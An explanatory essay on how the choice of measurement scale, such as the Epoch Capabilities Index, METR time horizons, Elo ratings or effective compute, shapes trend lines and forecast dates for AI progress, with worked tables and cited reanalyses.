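# How the choice of capability or effective-compute measure affects forecasts of AI progress

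## Measures of AI capability and what their numbers can mean

A measure of AI capability is a rule that assigns a number to each AI system. The number may be the share of test questions the system answers correctly, a rating from head-to-head contests with other systems, or the length of the software jobs it can finish. Researchers plot these numbers against release dates, fit a line to the points and extend the line to make a forecast. Large investments in AI infrastructure and debates about AI policy depend on how fast AI seems to be advancing (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

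Two of the best-known plots of AI progress have very different shapes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and its plot is close to a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, puts the gain of the best models at about 0.55 units a year. The other plot, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so its plot curves upward more and more steeply on a linear axis.

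Both plots cover largely the same models. The table below gives Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for three OpenAI models, along with the METR horizons listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The capability estimates for o1 and GPT-5 are for their "high" reasoning settings.

| Model | Release | Capability (Ho and colleagues' scale) | 50% time horizon (METR) |
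|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The two columns rank the models identically but differ on the relative size of the steps between them. The capability score rose by 0.68 from GPT-4 to o1 and by 0.37 from o1 to GPT-5, so the earlier step was nearly twice as large. In minutes, the increases were 36 and 140, so the later step was almost four times as large. Whether either column can show which step was the larger gain in capability depends on what kind of scale it is.

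### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory treats a measurement as a mapping from things to numbers that preserves relations among the things. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter that covers measurement in AI evaluation, calls such a mapping a "homomorphism". Scales differ in how many of these relations they preserve.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Exam marks are an example when they are used to measure mathematical ability. A pupil who scores 80 out of 100 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 40, but she isn't necessarily twice as good. Nor is the difference in ability between pupils scoring 80 and 60 necessarily the same as between pupils scoring 60 and 40. Replacing some hard questions with easy ones would change the gaps between their marks without changing anyone's ability.

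On an interval scale, the sizes of differences are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is a convention (the freezing point of water). Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so it is a ratio scale, on which ratios are meaningful too. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the hotter one is only 3.5% hotter.

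A useful test is to relabel the scale and see which statements stay true. Ordinal statements stay true under any order-preserving transformation, which keeps the ranking but may stretch or shrink the gaps, as taking logarithms does. Interval statements stay true only if the relabelling multiplies all the numbers by a positive constant and adds a constant, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratio statements stay true if the relabelling only multiplies them by a positive constant, as in the conversion from metres to feet.

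| Claim about AI | Weakest scale on which it has meaning |
|---|---|
| "Model B is better than model A" | Ordinal |
| "B to C was a bigger jump than A to B" | Interval |
| "Progress is accelerating" | Interval |
| "C is twice as capable as B" | Ratio |
| "Capability is growing exponentially" | Ratio |

The claim that AI progress is accelerating is an interval claim because it compares gains over equal periods. Suppose the best model scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same models score 0, 1, 2 and 3. They rank in the same order, but the gain is a steady 1 a year, so progress is not accelerating.

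Exponential growth requires more than acceleration. The quantity must grow by a constant factor over equal periods, and whether it does depends on where the scale's zero lies. Adding 10 to each of the original scores (1, 2, 4 and 8) gives 11, 12, 14 and 18, which still accelerate but no longer double.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the simplest score is a count:

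score = items answered correctly / items in the benchmark

The number of correct answers on a benchmark is a ratio scale, since 40 correct answers are twice 20. But as with exam marks, twice the score need not mean twice the ability. Scores also stop distinguishing between models near 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which both the original GPT and its more capable successor GPT-2 would score 0%. On WinoGrande, a much easier benchmark, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right, although o3 is the stronger model. The usable range may also be narrower than 0 to 100%, because random guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions and mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

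### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings

Contests offer another source of numbers. In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor has a positive strength *s*, and the chance that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

The odds that player *i* beats player *j* are then *s*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ. A player of strength 3 has odds of 3 to 1 against a player of strength 1 and wins 75% of their games. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and a player of strength zero would never win. Strength is therefore a ratio scale of winning odds. Its unit is arbitrary, because multiplying everyone's strength by ten changes no prediction.

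Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the logarithm of these strengths:

*R* = 400 · log₁₀(*s*) + constant

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means odds of 100 to 1, so equal gaps in Elo multiply the odds by equal factors. The rating has no true zero, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400 in any useful sense. If a competitor's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold every year, its Elo rating rises by a steady 400 points a year. The same record of wins therefore shows exponential growth when measured in odds and linear growth when measured in Elo.

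In AI, the contests are often comparisons in which people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. The method also works without a human judge or a second model if each test question serves as the opponent. A correct answer then counts as a win for the model and a wrong one as a loss. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess puzzles, which have their own Elo ratings. Statisticians call statistical models of this kind "item response models". They explain test results by the test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty, and often also by the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

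### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is close to an item response model in which each whole benchmark plays the part of one item. Its formula is:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's discrimination. The link function σ turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score between 0 and 100%. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

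To convert scores into capabilities, one can solve the formula for the gap, which gives *C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. If model A scores 88% and model B scores 27% on a benchmark with α = 1, the gap is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0, for A and ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1.0, for B. The two models are about three units apart. A model another three units above A would score 99.3%. The first three-unit step raises the score by 61 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 11. On a benchmark with α = 2, the same pair of scores would put A and B only one and a half units apart. The sizes of these gaps depend on the logistic curve, which is a conventional choice among several S-shaped curves.

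Nobody observes *C*, *D* or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then used a least-squares routine to adjust them all together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the team left out models with three or fewer results. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own test runs, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest come from outside sources, whose set-ups vary.

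The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if one adds the same constant to every capability and difficulty, or if one doubles all capabilities and difficulties and halves all discriminations. For the paper, Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI shifted and rescaled the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-5 therefore appears as 2.65 in the paper and 150 in the index.

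Epoch AI says that a single ECI value is meaningless by itself, but that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This treats ECI as an interval scale, so a model with twice the ECI of another is not twice as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI.

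By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. New results can slightly shift the values of older models, because each update refits all the data. A single ECI value corresponds to very different scores on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, which has an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a mock AIME (an American mathematics contest for school pupils) and 19% on FrontierMath.

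### METR's time horizon

METR's formula has nearly the same shape:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time that a skilled human takes on the task, *h* is the model's horizon and α is the steepness of the curve, which METR estimates for each model. When *t* = *h*, the expression inside the brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The logarithm of the horizon corresponds to capability in the ECI, and the logarithm of human time corresponds to difficulty. The important difference, as Kwa and colleagues note, is that the ECI method infers difficulty from how well AI models do, while METR bases it on how long humans take.

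The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five implies an α of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon and that α would succeed on a little over a third of two-hour tasks and about 12% of ten-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon more generally. For a given population of tasks, the horizon at success rate *q* is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which a model's average success rate is *q*. The definition works only if the average success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, and the horizon's value depends on the population of tasks. The calculation does not use release dates, so the definition does not guarantee METR's exponential trend, which is a finding about successive models.

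The original suite had 170 tasks in three groups:

- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- 7 tasks from RE-Bench, all of them eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering.
- 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take between one and 30 seconds.

One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, at eight hours, is to write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data.

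METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to time these tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of the professionals' attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's human time as the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts, and estimated it for 21 tasks that had no usable attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues scored every attempt as a success or a failure, using human performance as the threshold where a task had a continuous score, and gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

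METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian report that an expert supplied the human time for 29% of them. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and the new values generally fell within the old error ranges. The newest models then began to reach the limits of this suite too, and METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review.

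METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero, so it is a ratio scale of task length. If METR's contractors were all half as fast, every horizon would double, but the ratio between any two models' horizons and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found roughly this pattern. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks. That bias would not change all the human times by the same factor, so it could change the doubling time.

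The two formulas also explain most of the contrast between the two plots. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and checked it on the rest. The fit was good (R² = 0.85), and it gives this conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

*h* = exp(3.69 · *C* − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and 181 minutes for GPT-5's 2.65, both very close to the values in the table above. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The steep curve is therefore, to a good approximation, the straight line after an order-preserving transformation.

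### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text on which it trains. Training compute, which depends on both, is clearly a ratio scale, but it counts only what goes into a model and leaves out improvements in method. Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference algorithm would need to match a model's performance. An algorithm that needs a third of the compute for the same performance has a compute-equivalent gain of three, so it triples the effective compute from a given amount of training compute.

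### From score to trait, and from trait to use

Forecasters usually use a test score to estimate the trait that the test is meant to measure, such as skill at software engineering, and then use that trait to predict something people care about, such as whether AI can do a programmer's job. If the trait is *f*(score) and its practical importance is *g*(trait), the order of models is preserved as long as both functions are increasing. Comparisons between the sizes of gains stay valid only if *f* and *g* are both linear, unless their curves happen to cancel out. For ratios to stay valid, both lines would also have to pass through zero.

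Scores on these measures reflect the underlying trait fairly well, though not tightly. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot cleanly capture what AI models can do. Their formula predicts scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, with an average R² of 0.81, but Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

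Much less is known about how the measured trait relates to practical use. METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human completion times fit people new to a project, such as new hires or freelancers. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The tasks come mostly from software and have clear success criteria, which much paid work lacks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, as its own researchers do, and Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the results useful.

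## How a change of measure changes a forecast

To forecast from a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to the scores of past models and finds the date when the curve reaches a threshold that represents the capability of interest. Relabelling the scale can't change that date if the forecaster relabels the scores, curve and threshold together.

Applying an order-preserving transformation *g* to both the curve *f* and the threshold *T* leaves the forecast date *t** unchanged. Before the transformation, *t** is the day on which *f*(*t*) = *T*. Afterwards, the forecast date is the day on which *g*(*f*(*t*)) = *g*(*T*). Because *g* assigns different numbers to different levels, this equation holds only when *f*(*t*) = *T*, which happens only on *t**.

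For example, Kwa and colleagues calculate when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours (10,020 minutes), about a month of full-time work. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assume that horizons double every 218 days, so reaching 167 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years. The table shows the same calculation on a logarithmic scale and on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, with the minutes converted using Ho and colleagues' formula.

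| Scale | o1 | Threshold | Trend per year | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 39 | 10,020 | × 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Base-2 logarithm of minutes | 5.29 | 13.29 | + 1.68 | 4.8 |
| Capability (Ho and colleagues) | 2.23 | 3.74 | + 0.315 | 4.8 |

The date is the same in all three rows, although the trend is exponential in the first and a straight line in the other two. But forecasters who change the measure rarely convert the old curve and threshold to the new scale. They choose a new simple curve, fit it by minimising errors in the new units and pick a threshold that makes sense in those units, and each of these choices can change the date.

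### Straight lines on different scales

Two data points are enough to show how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, on 24 November. A forecaster could draw a straight line through these two points and extend it to 167 hours.

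| Scale on which the line is straight | Gain in 109 days | Gain still needed | Time after Opus 4.5 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 106 | 9,700 | 27 years | March 2053 |
| Square root of minutes | 3.26 | 82.2 | 7.5 years | June 2033 |
| Natural logarithm of minutes | 0.402 | 3.444 | 2.6 years | June 2028 |

All three lines pass exactly through both points, so the two scores give no reason to prefer one to another. The 25-year difference comes entirely from the choice of scale on which to draw a straight line. If the forecaster redraws the logarithmic line on a plot with a linear axis in minutes, it becomes an exponential curve and still reaches 167 hours in June 2028.

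The example is deliberately crude. METR later revised its estimates, and small errors change the result greatly. If only the value for Opus 4.5 were 10% lower, the logarithmic line would take 3.6 years and the line in minutes would take 39 years.

Older models help narrow the choice. The line in minutes reaches zero at the end of December 2024 and is negative before that, although o1 already had a horizon of about 40 minutes that month. The square-root line reaches zero in April 2024, a year after GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. The logarithmic line gives GPT-4 just over eight minutes, which is about twice the measured value but at least possible. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that, over the whole period since 2019, linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the horizons poorly, while an exponential had an R² of at least 0.96.

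Several good curves remain after the bad ones are ruled out. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It can always fit at least as well as a plain exponential, which is a limiting case of it. They kept the simpler curve because they had only 12 frontier models and expected extra parameters to overfit. This is ordinary statistical caution, but it judges simplicity in log-minutes, and philosophers have long debated whether simplicity can be independent of the chosen scale.

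*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, shows what the caution costs. Its author fitted an item response model in which each AI model's ability depends on its release date, and tried four shapes for that dependence. All four described the existing results about equally well. Their mean dates for a 50% horizon of one month were:

- September 2028 for a straight line, which means exponential growth in hours.
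- January 2028 for a power law.
- November 2027 for a quadratic.
- Almost never for a curve that saturates.

The three curves that keep rising reach this threshold within ten months of each other. The gap is more than two and a half years at a horizon of 125 years, which the quadratic reaches in December 2029 and the straight line in July 2032. A METR researcher replied that the data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly steeper power law. The author then added the older models and found the curves still fitted about equally well.

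### Errors in minutes and errors in percentages

Two forecasters can fit the same family of curves and still get different dates, because the scale also determines how much each error counts. Least-squares fitting minimises the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. If a curve misses GPT-4's four minutes by 20%, the gap is 0.8 minutes. If it misses Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by 20%, the gap is 64 minutes, which counts 6,400 times as much once squared. In log-minutes, the two misses count equally.

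The effect appears if one adds GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, to the example above and fits an exponential to all three points. Least squares in log-minutes gives a doubling time of 150 days, and the forecast reaches 167 hours two years after Opus 4.5. Least squares in minutes gives a doubling time of 183 days, and the forecast takes two and a half years to reach 167 hours. The second fit puts GPT-4's horizon at more than twice its measured value, but this error is only about four minutes, so it adds little to the total squared error.

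There is a good statistical case for fitting time horizons in logarithms, because ordinary least squares works best when the typical error is about the same size at every point. METR gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The second interval is about a hundred times as wide in minutes, but both run from about half the estimate to about double it, so the errors are similar in size on a log scale. This only concerns how to weigh past measurements and doesn't show that the trend will stay straight on that scale.

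The choice of error measure also matters at an earlier stage, when METR turns a model's successes and failures into a horizon. METR chooses the success curve that makes the observed results most probable. This method heavily penalises a curve for confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a test of this on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

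METR also tried other success curves, and fits that minimise squared error in the success rate. The reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the horizons of older models differed less. This unevenness matters for forecasts because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend without changing its slope. In Kwa and colleagues' example, halving every horizon delays the one-month date by only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8 years. A method that lowers only the newest horizons lengthens the doubling time. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which had an effect in this direction because it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less.

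### Thresholds in one measure's units

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about a month of working time, for two reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long new employees take to become useful.

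The equivalent threshold on Ho and colleagues' scale is 3.74, a number nobody working on that scale would choose. A forecaster using it might well choose a round 4 instead, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts to about 440 hours. At their rate of 0.55 units a year, a model would reach 3.74 about two years after GPT-5 and would reach 4 about six months after that. Both conversions also apply the formula far beyond the horizons of a few hours on which Ho and colleagues tested it.

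The date at which AI reaches a threshold in hours also depends on the tasks used. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. If both kinds of horizon doubled every seven months, visual computer use would reach a one-month horizon three to four years after software. Revising the software tasks also changes the forecast: when METR moved to the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Starting from each suite's estimate for Opus 4.5, the time to reach 167 hours falls from 2.3 years to 1.8. Both suites measure horizons in hours, but METR says the revision slightly changes the quantity it estimates.

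The threshold also includes a required success rate. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the straight-line trend reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length. For a task picked at random from those of the same length, it reaches that horizon in October 2030, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR researchers questioned the random-task figures, partly because the analysis treats estimated human completion times as measurements. Forecasters disagree just as much about how long a horizon would mark the automation of coding.

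### The sigmoid forecast of 2026

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes METR's trend by fitting a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons. A sigmoid is almost exponential at first, then passes an inflection point, where growth is fastest, and levels off. The paper places the inflection point in the past and concludes that growth is plateauing or possibly linear.

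METR had fitted a straight line by least squares in log-minutes, whereas the sigmoid is fitted by least squares in minutes. On that scale the early models have almost no influence, because the entire rise from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-4's few minutes is smaller than the uncertainty in any single estimate from 2025. The result therefore depends on a few recent models. On METR's original task suite, these included Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes in February 2025, o3 at 94 in April, GPT-5 at 138 in August and Opus 4.5 at 289 in November. The gain from one of these models to the next fell from 0.75 minutes a day to 0.39 and then rose to 1.4, which is weak evidence for a slowdown.

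The inflection point also depends on the scale. For a logistic curve, the most common sigmoid, with ceiling *a* and steepness *k*:

*h*(*t*) = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Measured in minutes, the horizon *h* grows fastest at *t*₀, when it is half the ceiling *a*. In log-minutes, the slope is *k*(1 − *h*/*a*), which falls from the start. The curve therefore has an inflection point only when plotted in minutes. The claim that there is a ceiling no model will exceed depends only on the order of the levels, so changing the scale doesn't affect whether it is true.

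Plateaus are hard to spot in advance because the logistic is nearly the same as the exponential *a*·e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)) well before *t*₀. When the horizon has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher. At the inflection point it is twice as high, and that twofold gap is about the size of METR's error bars for one model. Kwa and colleagues therefore thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before the horizons showed signs of levelling off.

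Later models are evidence against the sigmoid. If the curve had already passed its inflection point, its ceiling had to be less than twice its latest value. Even a curve through Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the highest estimate in METR's January table, would have a ceiling below 10 hours and 40 minutes. METR put Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. That estimate is shaky because it drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR excludes publicly available tasks. But the newest models have since reached the limits of METR's suite, at around 16 hours, which is above any ceiling this curve allows.

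The paper's second model is harder to reject. It treats capability as the product of a base component and a reasoning component, which begins with o1-preview in September 2024. Both components eventually level off unless there is another breakthrough. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish the two. The paper acknowledges that its models are tested only on the data used to fit them, that they have more parameters than METR's, and that multiplying the two components is an assumption that still needs validation. It also acknowledges that its comparison with METR is unfair because the two fits minimise different errors. Its stated aim is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

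*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the sigmoid as its main example of calling a plateau too early. A lesser example is the official forecasts that repeatedly expected solar power to stop growing. The essay accepts that every exponential ends eventually. When nobody understands the process behind a trend, it recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, the rule gives it another seven years, with a 22% chance of less than two. This is a reasonable check on confident claims of an imminent plateau, but the rule can be applied only once someone has decided which curve is the trend.

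### Comparisons that survive relabelling

Some comparisons avoid these problems because they use only the order of the scores. Every order-preserving transformation leaves these unchanged:

- The ranking of the models.
- The date on which a later model first matches a given earlier one.
- The time between those two models, in days or months.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is one example. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better.

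To judge significance, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the earlier model in at least 5% of these samples. If the open-weight model's central estimate must be strictly higher than the earlier model's, the lag grows from four months to six. Both lags depend only on which model scores higher, so taking the logarithm or the exponential of every ECI value would not change either one.

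Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. It ranks between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November. Relabelling the scale would not change this order.

Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and this number does depend on the scale. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, as Ho and colleagues found, a constant 8-point gap means a constant ratio between the time horizons of the two groups of models. The difference in minutes would then grow as both groups improve.

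The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones can still change with the test, because tests may rank models differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

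The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and measures the lag only on the day a model comes out. By that method, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, so its figure also includes the wait for the next open-weight release.

A lag gives a forecast without a fitted curve. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, so a four-month lag implies an open-weight equivalent in late August, and a six-month lag implies late October. The forecast assumes that the lag will hold steady, though Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The method also works only for levels that some model has already reached. No model has reached a one-month horizon, so forecasting that date still requires a curve and a scale to plot it on.

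## The view that some measures have natural units

One way to choose a scale is to look for a natural unit, whose size comes from something outside the test. Examples are an hour of work and the odds of winning a game. A percentage point on a benchmark is not a natural unit, because the benchmark's designers decide which questions to include and how much each one counts.

Lizka (2026) starts from this contrast in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, arguing that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks with an overall score, and that the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Her main example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its three original tiers. A model that scores 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor has solved 60 more problems. It could make the same gain because a better training method made it much stronger at mathematics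 in general, or because it picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all needed.

Even the ranking of two models can be doubtful. Lizka mentions two of Google's Gemini 3 models. One had solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard fourth tier, while the other had solved about 60% and 5%. She also doubts that merging many benchmarks into one index would remove the distortions, because benchmarks are far from independent. Twenty that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

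She is less concerned about measures that directly estimate a real-world quantity. Her examples include METR's time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, and uplift studies, which measure how much faster people do a job with AI help. Such measures are usually harder to obtain, but nobody has to invent a meaning for their units afterwards. She also accepts Elo ratings, whose units come from the game itself, although they are less informative about what people care about. She offers these views tentatively, as someone without a background in benchmarking, and discloses that a friend of hers co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper.

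### Hours of human work

The hour is the strongest candidate. Nobody at METR decides how long an hour is, and anyone who has hired a programmer has some idea of what one buys. Kwa and colleagues describe what the lengths in their task suite amount to:

- Tasks under a minute mostly test professional knowledge.
- At ten minutes, a task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package.
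- At about an hour come the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own.
- At eight hours, tasks are valuable software projects.

A move from one hour to eight therefore tells a manager something that a move from 130 to 140 on the ECI does not.

Hours of work also add up, which makes task length a clear ratio scale. Two four-hour jobs done one after the other take eight hours, and an employer who pays by the hour pays twice as much for both as for one.

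Horizons do not add up the way task lengths do. If an eight-hour job splits into two four-hour halves, a model with a four-hour horizon might succeed on each half 50% of the time. It would then complete the whole job only 25% of the time, assuming the two results are independent. Task length has a ratio scale, and a model's horizon is a point on that scale. It is therefore safer to say that an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one than to say that a model with an eight-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon.

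### Straight lines and their track record

A different defence doesn't depend on what the unit means. If progress on a measure has followed a straight line for years, the line may be useful for forecasting even if it is unclear what the measure captures. Joel Becker (joelbkr), who works at METR and is one of Kwa's co-authors, defends this use of trend lines in *Straight lines on graphs*. In his experience, people rarely come to trust the lines through argument. They usually do so after noticing that the lines predicted better than their own informal guesses about AI.

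joelbkr extends the idea across kinds of work. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, but his starting assumption is that it improves at a similar rate on all of them, with a doubling every three to seven months. He applies this even to writing quality and research taste. He doesn't think it is literally true, and he describes the essay as an illustration more than as evidence.

In one test, Kwa and colleagues left out the very short tasks, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019 when extended backwards. They also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the less messy ones but improved at a similar rate on both, as one would expect if the trend's level varies between kinds of work but its slope does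 not.

Other results fit a single trend less well. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. Part of the difference may come from the human times. The SWE-bench times were estimates for engineers who already knew the code a little, and for the easiest tasks they were especially low compared with the times of METR's contractors. The slope had also changed by January 2026, when METR reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, a doubling every three and a half months. A seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of 2.4, so extending the original trend line would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

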